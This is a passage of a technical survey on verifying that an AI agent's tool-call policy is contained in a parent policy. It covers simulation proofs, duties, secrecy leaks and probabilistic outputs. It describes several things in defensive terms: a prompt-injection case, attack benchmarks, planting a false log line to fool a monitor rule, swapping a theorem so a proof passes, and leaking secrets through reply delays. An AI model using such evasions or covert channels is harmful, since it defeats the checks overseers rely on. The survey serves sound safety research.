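Two simplifications make this possible. First, once a total has passed its cap, its exact size no longer matters, so the analysis can treat all such totals alike. Second, any breach of a per-recipient cap involves a single recipient, so the analysis needs to follow only one. This removes the growth that produced 26 billion combinations for ten customers. Ray's result concerns one policy at a time, so it doesn't by itself provide an algorithm for comparing two.

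### Languages for rules about tool calls

Several recent systems let developers write rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Many of them use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "once" to ordinary logic. The support agent's email rule becomes

always (external email → ¬ once (read payment record)),

where "once" means "at some earlier point".

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use three terms about the past: "previous", "once" and "since". A rule can limit each term to a time window or to events about the same customer or order. They wrote the system in Lean and proved that its decision matches the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history. The proof guarantees that the system evaluates a policy correctly, but it does not show whether that policy lies within another.

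Rules often have to connect data from different tool calls. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a rule that the agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up a user by email address and that user placed the order. Their system translates such rules into formulas for an SMT solver. A state machine for this rule would have to record which users the agent has identified, so its size would depend on the number of users.

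Some rules require an action to happen later in a run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. A checker can't find a violation of this rule until the run ends, because the agent may still add a citation. The paper leaves such rules to an offline check of the completed trace.

A single sequence can also misrepresent what happened, because the order of events in a log may be accidental when several agents work at once. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) therefore record which events may have influenced which others. In their main example, an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Their Datalog rule blocks the email because it depends on both untrusted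 and confidential material. The rule would allow an email that depended only on a public document.

Containment can fail when the parent and child policies use different kinds of history. Suppose one agent reads a payment record, and then another agent, which has had no contact with the first, emails a customer. If the child policy restricts only emails that the read could have influenced, it allows this one. If the parent policy forbids any email after the read in the same session, the child allows an action that the parent forbids, even though both rules are meant to prevent the same leak.

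### What offline checks have found

Most published measurements test recorded runs against a single policy. Fewer compare what different policies allow.

Tiffany and colleagues come closest to measuring what rules about sequences add to a list of permitted tools. For each task, they had a language model write both a list of tools and a policy in their own policy language. They then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and asked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This in effect tests whether each one stays within a parent policy that forbids only the attack.

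They used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has short office and banking tasks, and Toolathlon has longer tasks across 32 applications:

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Tiffany and colleagues' policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The gap is largest on Toolathlon, where the researchers chose attacks that misuse tools the task needs. A list of tools can't stop such an attack without also stopping the task. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the lists also had no limits on arguments. A list with good argument limits would probably have blocked some of the same attacks.

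The test also isn't a proof, because policies in this language can include any Python function and no algorithm can compare all such policies. The researchers first checked whether a policy ruled out a tool that the attack needed. They then replayed known attacks and had a language model search for others, and people judged the remaining cases. An attack that all these checks missed would count as blocked.

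**Replaying recorded runs is simpler, but depends on what the records contain.** Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. They replayed recorded runs through an existing monitoring tool without running any agent. The rules flagged 347 of the 483 attack chains in STAC (71.8 per cent) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1 per cent). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent), which is too many for automatic blocking.

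The high rate of false alarms came mainly from the data. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that the researchers examined contained an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. A rule that forbids payments without approval therefore flagged every payment, just as a rule about single requests would. None of the benchmarks recorded times either, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

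Approvals appear in records where users can reply. In 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

A rule that actually used the history worked better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this cut false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, although there were only 25 such runs. The share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

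An attacker could defeat this rule by changing the history. When the researchers planted one line that listed the attacker's account as a known recipient, 94 per cent of the flagged runs passed. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if a lookup that the agent had actually made returned the name. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection rate didn't change. A proof of trace refinement has the same weakness, since it holds only if the events in the trace really happened.

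Replaying runs can also reveal violations that nobody noticed at the time. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for retail, airline and telecom agents in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They replayed unguarded runs by five Qwen models and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed data. When they turned their guard on, it stopped 1,702 calls, 411 of which (24 per cent) broke a rule about earlier events. In most of those 411 cases, the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the record it was trying to change. The models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

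Following rules about order is also difficult for larger models. Kamath and colleagues report that, without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 per cent and GPT-5 83.7 per cent for following such rules, though both models date from 2025. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models artificial tasks with prescribed procedures and scored six aspects of each run, including the choice of branch and the arguments. Every model had its lowest pass rate on the overall order of calls. Designers therefore can't rely on the child's model to follow a parent policy's rules about order unaided.

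**A rule about order can also block the steps it requires.** *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for tool calls. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never start. The rule would still pass a containment check as a child policy.

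Automatic checks against the tools' descriptions repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 per cent for a retailer because of structural defects such as this. Replaying runs that had completed their task correctly exposed a different kind of error, in which one rule would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls to one tool. The three researchers work for the company that developed the system, and their paper is still a preprint.

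Methods for comparing two complete agent policies are less developed. Yu and colleagues note that the Datalog system by Palumbo and colleagues analyzes whether one rule covers another, but that its published results don't report how often this analysis finds a problem. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a system whose policies can hide parts of a tool's response as well as block calls. Two of its policies may allow the same calls but reveal different fields of a customer's record. A comparison of tool calls alone would treat them as equivalent, so the events being compared have to include the data each tool returns. The paper leaves for future work a proof that an agent's policy stays within its owner's.

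## Proving containment by matching states

Searching through pairs of states becomes impractical when a policy has too many states, such as the 26 billion combinations of refund totals for ten customers. A proof can cover all of them at once. The prover writes down which parent states correspond to which child states, then shows that the correspondence still holds after every step the child can take. Such a correspondence is called a simulation.

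### Two obligations

Let R be a relation between child states and parent states. It is a forward simulation if it meets two conditions:

1. Start: R relates every starting state of the child to some starting state of the parent.
2. Step: whenever R relates c to p and the child can move from c to c′, the parent has a matching move from p to some state p′, and R relates c′ to p′.

If the child's step has a visible event, the parent must perform the same event, and it may take hidden steps before or after it. If the child's step is hidden, the parent may take only hidden steps or stay where it is. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) gives this definition and notes that it implies containment of traces. For any trace of the child, the first condition provides a parent state to start from. The second provides a parent move for each of the child's steps and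 leaves the two in corresponding states, so it applies again to the next step. The parent can therefore produce the same trace, and the proof requires reasoning only about single steps.

A refinement mapping is a function f that assigns one parent state to each child state. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, require f to preserve the visible part of the state, to map starting states to starting states, and to map each child step to either a parent step or no change. A fourth condition applies only if the parent also requires something to happen eventually, such as every task finishing.

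Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025), in *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, use a vending machine as an example. The simple version tracks coins and a stock of drinks. The detailed version has separate stocks of soda and water, and customers select a drink before they receive it. The mapping sets

stock = soda + water.

Selling a soda lowers this sum by one, so it matches a sale in the simple version. Selecting a drink changes neither the sum nor the number of coins, so the simple version stays in the same state.

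### The proof for the support agent

The repaired child of the support agent has the parent's email rule and its own $300 session limit. Suppose refunds can now be any number of cents and the child can also write notes to itself. The parent's rules don't cover notes, so `note` is a hidden step.

The child's state consists of Before or After (whether it has read the payment record), the total s refunded so far, and its notes n. The parent's state consists of Unread or Read and a total. The mapping is

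f(Before, s, n) = (Unread, s)
f(After, s, n) = (Read, s).

The child starts in Before with a total of $0 and no notes. The mapping sends this to Unread with a total of $0, which is where the parent starts. That meets the first obligation. The second has four cases:

| Child's step | When the child allows it | Why the parent can match it |
|---|---|---|
| `refund` of x dollars | 0 < x ≤ 100 and s + x ≤ 300 | Then x ≤ 500 and s + x ≤ 1,000, and both totals become s + x |
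| `read` | Always | The parent always allows it, and the two move to After and Read |
| `email` | Only in Before | The parent is in Unread, where it allows email, and neither state changes |
| `note` | Always | The parent stays where it is, because f ignores the notes |

These four cases prove containment for every refund amount and every session length. The proof is the same length whether amounts are counted in dollars or cents. If both policies had a separate limit for each of ten customers, s would become a list of ten totals and each refund would change one entry, but there would still be four cases.

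For the original child, which lacked the email rule, the proof fails at `email` after `read`, where the search found its counterexample. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a counterexample, because a proof can also fail when the prover chooses the wrong relation.

### When the child's state records too little

Suppose a developer replaces the $300 limit with a limit of three refunds, each of at most $100, and the child stores only the number of refunds so far, k. Containment still holds, because three such refunds come to at most $300. But there is no refinement mapping, because k doesn't determine the parent's total. When k = 2, for example, that total could be any amount up to $200.

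The remedy is a history variable, an extra part of the child's state that records the past without affecting what the child does. Here it is the total refunded so far, h, and the mapping uses h as the parent's total. The prover first shows that

h ≤ 100k

is an invariant, meaning that it is true in every state the child can reach. It is true at the start, when both sides are zero. Each refund then adds at most 100 to the left side and exactly 100 to the right. Since k never exceeds 3, the total never exceeds $300, so the parent can match every refund.

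The history variable exists only in the proof, so the deployed child doesn't need it. The variable must not block any step that the child could take without it. Otherwise a prover could add a variable that stops refunds at $300 and prove containment for a safer child than the deployed one.

A forward simulation needs no extra variable in this example, because a relation can match one child state with many parent states. R relates k to every total of at most 100 × k.

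### When the parent commits too early

In the next example, containment holds but no forward simulation exists:

| State | Possible events |
|---|---|
| Parent, P0 | a, leading to P1 or P2 |
| Parent, P1 | b, leading to the end |
| Parent, P2 | c, leading to the end |
| Child, C0 | a, leading to C1 |
| Child, C1 | b or c, leading to the end |

Event a determines whether the parent can perform b or c next, while the child can still perform either. Both have the same four traces: ⟨⟩, ⟨a⟩, ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨a, c⟩. A forward simulation would have to relate C1 to P1 or P2. Neither works, because the child can perform both b and c from C1, but the parent can't perform c from P1 or b from P2. A history variable doesn't help, because the past at C1 is always ⟨a⟩.

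Such a parent can arise when someone writes a policy as a list of approved procedures. One might be to open a ticket and issue a refund, and another to open a ticket and pass it to a manager. The parent's machine picks a procedure when it opens the ticket, whereas the child reads the ticket before picking one.

By the mid-1980s, researchers knew that a refinement mapping might require history variables. According to Lamport's notes on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Jim Saxe then found a simple example for which history variables weren't enough. Abadi and Lamport illustrate the problem with a system that displays ten arbitrary values in turn. The specification chooses all ten values before displaying any, while the implementation chooses each value as it is displayed.

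**Prophecy variables.** Their remedy is a prophecy variable, which guesses what the child will do next. In the example, the child's event a now also sets a guess, which is either b or c. This splits C1 into two states:

- (C1, guess b) allows only b, and the mapping sends it to P1.
- (C1, guess c) allows only c, and the mapping sends it to P2.

The parent can now match every step. The child has lost no traces, because either guess is possible after *a*. In general, for every original step and every guess that may hold after it, the extended child must be able to take that step from some guess before it. This is the rule for history variables with time reversed.

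**Backward simulation.** This method gets the same result without an extra variable. It requires a relation R that meets three conditions:

- R relates every child state to at least one parent state.
- R relates the child's starting states only to starting states of the parent.
- If the child moves from c to c′ and R relates c′ to p′, the parent has a matching move to p′ from some state that R relates to c.

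In the example, R relates C1 to both P1 and P2. To find the parent's run for ⟨a, c⟩, the prover works backwards from the end. The last event, c, must have come from P2, which the parent can reach from P0 by a. An endless run has no last state to start from, so in that case each child state must correspond to only finitely many parent states.

**Rewriting the parent.** A third remedy is to make the parent deterministic. P1 and P2 then merge into one state that allows both b and c, and an ordinary forward simulation works. *Proving linearizability using forward simulations* (2017) explains that forward simulation can prove every true containment when the parent is deterministic, and gives easier automation as the reason to prefer it.

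The support agent's parent is already deterministic, because the events so far determine its total and whether it is in Unread or Read. Any policy whose decisions depend only on a log of past events is deterministic in the same way. Most permission rules are of this kind, so they don't need prophecy variables.

Refinement mappings can also fail when the parent takes more steps than the child to do the same thing. Abadi and Lamport describe two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One advances by a second at each step and the other by ten. The faster clock's display can change every six steps, but the slower one needs 60, so no function can match them step for step. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a guide for engineers, solves this with a stuttering variable, which adds steps that change nothing else. Forward simulation avoids the problem because it lets the parent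 take several hidden steps for one of the child's.

### The completeness theorem

Abadi and Lamport proved that history and prophecy variables are enough under three conditions. They describe each system as a state machine together with a supplementary condition, which usually states duties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". With the child as the implementation and the parent as the specification, the conditions are:

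- The child is machine closed. Its supplementary condition doesn't rule out any finite sequence of steps that its state machine allows.
- The parent has finite invisible nondeterminism. After any finite number of visible steps, there are only finitely many possibilities for its hidden state.
- The parent is internally continuous. If it forbids a complete run, one can tell this from the run's visible part, which may be endless, and a finite portion of the run including its hidden states.

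If these conditions hold and every visible behaviour of the child is also one of the parent's, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to the child so that a refinement mapping to the parent exists. The journal version, *The existence of refinement mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1991), has the same three conditions.

The support agent and its child meet all three conditions. Neither has duties, the parent's hidden state depends only on past events, and any parent with only safety properties is internally continuous.

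One of Abadi and Lamport's counterexamples shows why the second condition is needed. The parent picks any whole number as a hidden limit and counts up towards it. The child counts up without picking a limit but must eventually stop. Both produce the same visible sequences of numbers. A prophecy variable would have to predict the parent's limit, which could be any of infinitely many numbers, but the variable may have only finitely many possible values in each state. So no refinement mapping exists, even with both kinds of variable.

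The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't make one easy to find. In Abadi and Lamport's construction, the history variable stores the child's entire run so far, and the prophecy variable stores the beginning of a parent run that looks the same from outside. For a practical proof, somebody has to find something much smaller to store, such as the refund total h.

### What the prover must know about the child

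Both obligations cover all the child's states and steps, so the prover needs a description of them. A hand-written workflow provides one as a graph, which might specify that the agent goes from an identity check to either a refund or a manager. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts such graphs from programs written with the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

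A language model provides no such description. Its next action depends on billions of learned numbers and all the text it has received so far. Even a developer who has those numbers can't turn them into a usable formula for predicting when the model will request a refund. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see the numbers.

The prover can instead assume that the model may request anything, and prove that the program around it lets through only what the parent allows. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves a result about such a program, the agent framework PocketFlow, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its two main lemmas are the obligations above, that the starting states match and that the abstract model can match each step that crosses the framework's boundary. The paper describes its guarantees as independent of the model's alignment, that is, of whether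 the model has good aims.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to check whether a workflow is well formed, and a language model to judge whether individual steps in recorded runs met their conditions. The model's judgments can help locate a fault, but they don't prove that a step met its conditions.

**A narrower grant can allow a new sequence.** Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, apply simulation to permissions that calls use up. Suppose that the parent has two single-use grants, and each refund uses up the first grant that fits:

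| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Refund customer 123 or 456 | Refund customer 123 |
| Child | Refund customer 456 | Refund customer 123 |

Each of the child's grants lies within the parent's, but the child can refund customer 123 and then customer 456, which the parent can't do. Under the parent's policy, refunding customer 123 uses up the first grant, which leaves no grant for customer 456.

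Shivakumar and colleagues study widening a permission rather than restricting it, and warn that this can break a legitimate workflow. They therefore require a simulation between the old and new lists of grants. Such a simulation always exists when the change is to increase a quota, add a grant at the end, or reorder independent grants. For other changes to finite quotas, Lean checks a proposed simulation. The same kind of simulation proves containment if the child's grants are the old list and the parent's are the new one. Their real-world example is a quota increase in an open-source agent application.

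In *Tether* (2026), a language model writes the proof. The Lean proofs show, by induction on trace length, that a policy for monitoring agents preserves seven safety properties in every finite trace it allows. This amounts to containment in a parent policy that requires only those seven properties. The proofs don't compare two full agent policies.

### How much work the proofs take

The best-known example of a large refinement proof is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that the C code refines an abstract specification, with an executable specification in between. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20 person-years for the original proof, which the developers have since extended. The original took about 200,000 lines of proof to cover 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 for each line. A support agent's policy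 is far smaller than a kernel, so its proof should take much less work, but these figures explain why few organisations have attempted such proofs by hand.

Language models are reducing the work needed to write these proofs. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues had models write code for distributed data stores and proofs that the code refines a specification. Their system succeeded on all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 for each. Experts had previously needed 9 to 12 months for one comparable proof. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each succeeded on only two of the seven with the same budget, though newer models may do better.

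According to Agarwal and colleagues, ordinary coding agents failed because they finished the code before trying to prove it. Their system develops the code and proof together, leaving placeholders for unfinished parts. The proof checker Rocq tests each partial version, so the system can abandon a bad design early. A final audit confirms that no placeholders remain and that the result isn't trivial. A similar audit would catch a child policy that allows nothing. The reported cost doesn't include writing the specifications, which the researchers did with an expert.

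Smaller models are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. A failed attempt only wastes time, because the proof checker rejects it.

A model could still get a proof accepted by replacing the theorem with an easier one. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), which checks that a compiler's changes preserve a program's meaning, does not let the model edit the theorem or the two programs being compared. For a containment proof, people should likewise control the parent policy, the child policy and the statement that the child lies within the parent. The model can change the relation R and the invariants, because a bad choice only makes the proof fail.

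Lee and Kang (2026) proved in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* that a processor design with any number of cores refines the specification of its instruction set. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof. They could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, but needed approval to change the design or the specifications.

The agents also found that one of the intermediate specifications wrongly allowed behaviour that the one above it did not, and they proposed the right fix. In another case, an agent extended the instruction-set specification with operations that read and write memory in a single step. Its version made each write visible only after all the core's earlier writes, but the processor can make it visible sooner. Lee and Kang corrected this by having the specification promise the write in advance.

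## Duties, secrets and probabilities that containment does not protect

A proof of trace refinement, whether by search or simulation, guarantees that the child does nothing its parent forbids. It doesn't guarantee that the child carries out its duties or keeps secrets as well as the parent does, or that harmful behaviour that is rare in the parent stays rare in the child.

### Duties

Suppose the support agent's parent policy also requires an audit log entry after every refund. A child issues one refund and stops without logging it. Its only traces are ⟨⟩ and ⟨refund⟩. The parent has both, because every beginning of its trace ⟨refund, log⟩ is also a trace, so the trace check passes.

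The log rule is a liveness property, which means that a run can still satisfy it whatever has happened so far. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use Alpern and Schneider's definition, under which L is a liveness property if

∀t ∃t′: t ≤ t′ ∧ t′ ∈ L.

Here t is any finite trace, t′ is an infinite one, and t ≤ t′ means that t′ begins with t. A finite trace can violate a safety property but not a rule like this one, because the missing log entry could still come next.

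A company can often replace a duty with a safety property that the trace check does cover:

- It can require the log entry before the refund. The rule then concerns only the order of events.
- It can have the refund tool write the entry, so that the refund and its entry are a single event.
- It can set a deadline, such as 60 seconds. Both machines then need an event for each passing second, and the child's machine must keep producing that event after the agent stops. Otherwise a child that stops also stops the clock, and the check passes.

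Comparing complete runs also works. Clarkson and Schneider treat a system as a set of endless executions, where a program that halts repeats its last state forever. Under this definition, the child that halts after its refund has an execution that the parent lacks, so containment fails. But a child that never issues a refund still obeys the log rule, because it has nothing to log.

CSP has a stronger comparison that records what a process can refuse to do. A failure is a pair (s, X), which means that the process can perform the trace s and then reach a state where it refuses every event in the set X. Only stable states count, meaning states with no hidden step available. Failures refinement requires

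traces(C) ⊆ traces(P) and failures(C) ⊆ failures(P).

After ⟨refund⟩, the child that stops can refuse `log`. The parent can't, so (⟨refund⟩, {log}) is a counterexample.

Used carelessly, this check also rejects legitimate children. A child without permission to send email refuses `email`, while its parent accepts it. Whoever writes the parent policy therefore has to separate what the agent may do from what it must do. CSP can express the difference with an internal choice, written `|~|`, which the process makes by itself:

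```
Parent = (refund -> log -> Parent) |~| STOP
```

`STOP` is a process that does nothing. This parent may decline to issue a refund, but it must log every refund it issues. Four possible children then give these results:

| Child | Traces | Failures | Failures and divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues refunds and logs them | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Issues a refund and stops | Pass | Fail | Fail |
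| Issues a refund, then writes notes to itself forever | Pass | Pass | Fail |

After its refund, the child in the last row can always write another note. Notes are hidden steps, so the child never reaches a stable state, and the failures check has no refusal to compare. A process that can take hidden steps forever is said to diverge. Under the strictest of the three checks, the child may diverge only where the parent can. According to Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, part of the FDR documentation, a counterexample to this check can be an event the parent can't perform, a refusal the parent can't make, or a divergence the parent doesn't have.

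The idle child passes all three checks because this parent may decline every refund. If the parent's definition did not include `|~| STOP`, the idle child would fail, but so would a child whose job involves no refunds.

Even the strictest check can miss a lost duty if the parent is ambiguous. Stock and colleagues give a CSP example in which the parent can perform *a* and then *b*, or perform *a* and stop. A child that performs *a* and stops passes the check, although it has lost the trace ⟨a, b⟩. Similarly, if a parent policy listed both "refund, then log" and an older procedure, "refund", as approved, a child that never logs refunds could pass. Stock and colleagues attribute the problem to the parent, which can be in either of two states after the same event. Making the parent deterministic forces the policy's author to choose between the procedures.

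Simulation proofs have a similar gap. The proof for the support agent matched each note by leaving the parent where it was, so the same proof would also work for a child that writes notes forever. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) observes that forward simulation is known not to preserve liveness. To close the gap, the prover can find a whole number that falls with every hidden step and can't go below zero. If the software allows at most 50 notes between visible events, the number of notes remaining is such a number.

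Language models make it particularly hard to prove that an agent will fulfil its duties. A prover who assumes that the model may choose any action must also assume that it may choose none, and so cannot prove that it will write a required log entry. The proof has to rely on ordinary software, such as a refund tool that writes the entry itself.

### Secrets that a narrower policy reveals

Suppose the parent may answer a customer after any whole number of minutes from 1 to 8. The company gives each customer a secret risk rating from 1 to 8, and the child waits as many minutes as the customer's rating. The parent allows all these delays, so every trace of the child is a trace of the parent. But anyone who knows the child's rule can read the rating from the delay. If all ratings are equally likely, each reply carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A child that used its delays to encode a four-digit PIN would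 need five replies, because 8⁵ = 32,768 is more than the 10,000 possible PINs.

The leak occurs because the child lacks some of the parent's traces. The parent allows all 64 combinations of rating and delay, so a customer who waits five minutes could have any rating. The child allows only eight of them, one for each rating.

An ordinary business rule can have the same effect. Suppose the parent may send any customer a notice that a payment is delayed, and the child may send it only to customers under fraud review. The child's permissions are a subset of the parent's, so the child passes the solver's comparison too. But a customer who knows the child's rule and receives the notice from it can infer that they are under fraud review.

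Combining two harmless policies can also create a leak. Suppose one policy requires a manager's approval for any reply within an hour to a customer under review, and the customer can't see the approval. Another forbids the child to request approvals. Under either policy alone, any customer might receive a fast reply. Under both, a customer who receives a fast reply can infer that they aren't under review. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows that intersecting two systems doesn't generally preserve this kind of secrecy. This matters for delegation because intersecting permissions is a standard way to narrow a grant.

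### Why refinement does not preserve secrecy

In 1989, Jacob showed that a correct refinement of a specification may not preserve its information-flow security. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes his work as one of the first on this problem.

McLean explained why by considering the requirement that everything an outsider can see be possible with every secret input. A system that allows all traces meets this requirement. Keeping only the traces in which the system repeats each secret input as its next public output gives a refinement that breaks it. If the requirement were a rule about single traces, every subset of a system that satisfied it would satisfy it too, so it must be a rule about the whole set of traces.

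Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's own set of traces is a member. Refinement always preserves a hyperproperty H exactly when H is subset-closed:

if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H.

Generalized noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, isn't subset-closed. For any two traces t₁ and t₂, it requires a third trace with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. In the reply example, t₁ might have a rating of 3 and a three-minute delay, and t₂ a rating of 7 and a seven-minute delay. The parent has the required third trace, with a rating of 3 and a seven-minute delay, but the child doesn't.

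Hyperproperties can cover averages as well as secrets. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. A child that handles only the slowest cases can violate this requirement, even though the parent sometimes takes just as long.

*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) uses a definition in which an observer knows a fact if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the observer. Narrowing a policy can make some states unreachable, so the observer has fewer possibilities to consider and may know more.

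They apply this definition to a system for reviewing conference papers. Every committee member can see how many papers each reviewer has. Alice can also see which papers each reviewer has, except papers she wrote. If a reviewer has five papers and Alice can see only four of them, she can deduce that the fifth is one of hers. A comparison of read permissions would miss this because she never reads the hidden assignment. Koleini and colleagues use a model checker to test what each user could deduce.

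Some researchers call the loss of secrecy the "refinement paradox". *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that this name may be an overstatement, because refinement aims to preserve the properties a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That seems right for agent policies. "Reply after 1 to 8 minutes" could mean that the company doesn't care how long the agent takes, or that customers must not be able to learn anything from the delay. Both meanings allow the same traces, so the company has to write the secrecy requirement separately.

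### Ways to protect secrets

One solution is to require observational determinism, which means that any two runs that look the same to the outsider at the start must continue to look the same, whatever the secrets are. This property is subset-closed, so if the parent satisfies it, so does every child whose traces are contained in the parent's. The parent in the reply example violates it because its delay can vary. A parent that always replies after exactly eight minutes satisfies it, and its children can't use the delay to leak anything.

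Requiring determinism also rules out harmless variation. A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so its full text will usually fail the requirement. A company could still apply the requirement to the delay, the choice of template and the refund amount, and treat free text as a separate risk.

A standard test for noninterference in CSP without time hides the secret events and checks whether the remaining process is deterministic. Roscoe writes in *Checking Noninterference in Timed CSP* that this test is problematic when the model includes time. If a process offers an event until a certain moment, the event is still possible at that moment, so some processes stay nondeterministic under any refinement. Roscoe therefore proposes a different definition of noninterference for timed systems. A company that wants to check reply delays should use a method designed for timed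 systems.

A checker can also test the child directly by comparing pairs of runs. It gives two copies of the child the same public inputs but different secrets, and looks for a difference that an outsider could see. In the reply example, with ratings of 3 and 7, one copy replies after three minutes while the other is still waiting. Treating the two copies as one combined machine turns a question about two traces into an ordinary safety check. If the child has n states, the combined machine has at most n².

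Some leaks require more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Suppose there are three shares and a child may email one in each session. Three sessions can then reveal the secret, although no single session does. The checker has to combine three copies of the child to find this leak. If the rule must hold for every possible k, no fixed number of copies is enough.

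This method works for a rule if a fixed number of finite traces can prove any violation. It doesn't work in general for generalized noninterference, because a violation there is a missing trace, which more traces could always supply.

Another approach compares how much the child and the parent reveal. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* calls a refinement "ignorance-preserving" if moving from the specification to the implementation never increases an attacker's access to hidden information. This condition rejects the child in the reply example, because an attacker who sees a five-minute delay is left with eight possible ratings under the parent but only one under the child.

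McLean gives conditions under which removing traces is safe. Roughly, whenever secrecy depends on a trace that the child has removed, the child must still have another trace with the same relevant inputs and outputs. For example, a child can safely drop the eight-minute delay for every customer. This leaves 56 of the 64 combinations of delay and rating, and each remaining delay is still compatible with all eight ratings.

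Agents that run at the same time need more care. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) notes that methods designed for sequential programs can skip the intermediate steps in which another process could observe a secret. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a shared data structure that refines a simpler version in which each operation takes a single step. Some ways of scheduling the processes can force a public variable to match a secret one in the refined version, although none can in the simpler version.

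The proposed solution, strong observational refinement, compares schedules as well as traces. For each way of scheduling the child, there must be a way of scheduling the parent that produces the same observable runs. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* reports that Attiya and Enea proved forward simulation is sufficient for this, but it gives a counterexample with infinite runs, where forward simulation fails to preserve a hyperproperty that requires something to happen eventually. The result also depends on the parent keeping its secrets under every schedule, so it wouldn't help with the reply delays, where a scheduler that could see the rating could make the parent leak it too.

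Generalized noninterference and Morgan's definition both restrict which secrets remain possible but not how likely each one is, so a child can satisfy either while leaking almost everything. Suppose that 93 per cent of the time the child waits as many minutes as the customer's rating, and that it chooses each of the other seven delays 1 per cent of the time. All 64 combinations of rating and delay remain possible. But if the ratings are equally common, a customer who waits five minutes has a rating of 5 with 93 per cent probability. McLean describes a similar attack, in which a hostile program floods a system with secret requests to make a particular public message less likely.

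### Probabilities

Comparing what is possible is even less useful when the child and parent are language models. A model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score zᵢ, and the usual formula converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. If the software samples from all the tokens, every sequence up to the maximum length is possible, unless rounding reduces a probability to zero. Two models with the same tokens and maximum length then have the same set of possible outputs, so each model's set contains the other's, even if one model is helpful and the other almost always tries to steal money.

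Many systems truncate the choice, for instance by sampling only from the k most likely tokens. Containment can then fail, but it depends on the order of the tokens and not on how dangerous they are. Suppose there are three options and the software keeps the top two:

| Option | Parent's probability | Child's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refund | 50% | 60% |
| Ask a manager | 30% | 10% |
| Delete the record | 20% | 30% |

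The parent can issue a refund or ask a manager, while the child can issue a refund or delete the record. A modest change in the probabilities has allowed the child to delete the record, which its parent never does.

A more useful comparison ignores behaviour rarer than some threshold, such as one in a million. The threshold has to apply to a type of action, not to an exact sequence of tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, even though it is the most likely output. A million different ways of making the same forbidden request could each have a probability of one in a billion, for a combined probability of one in a thousand.

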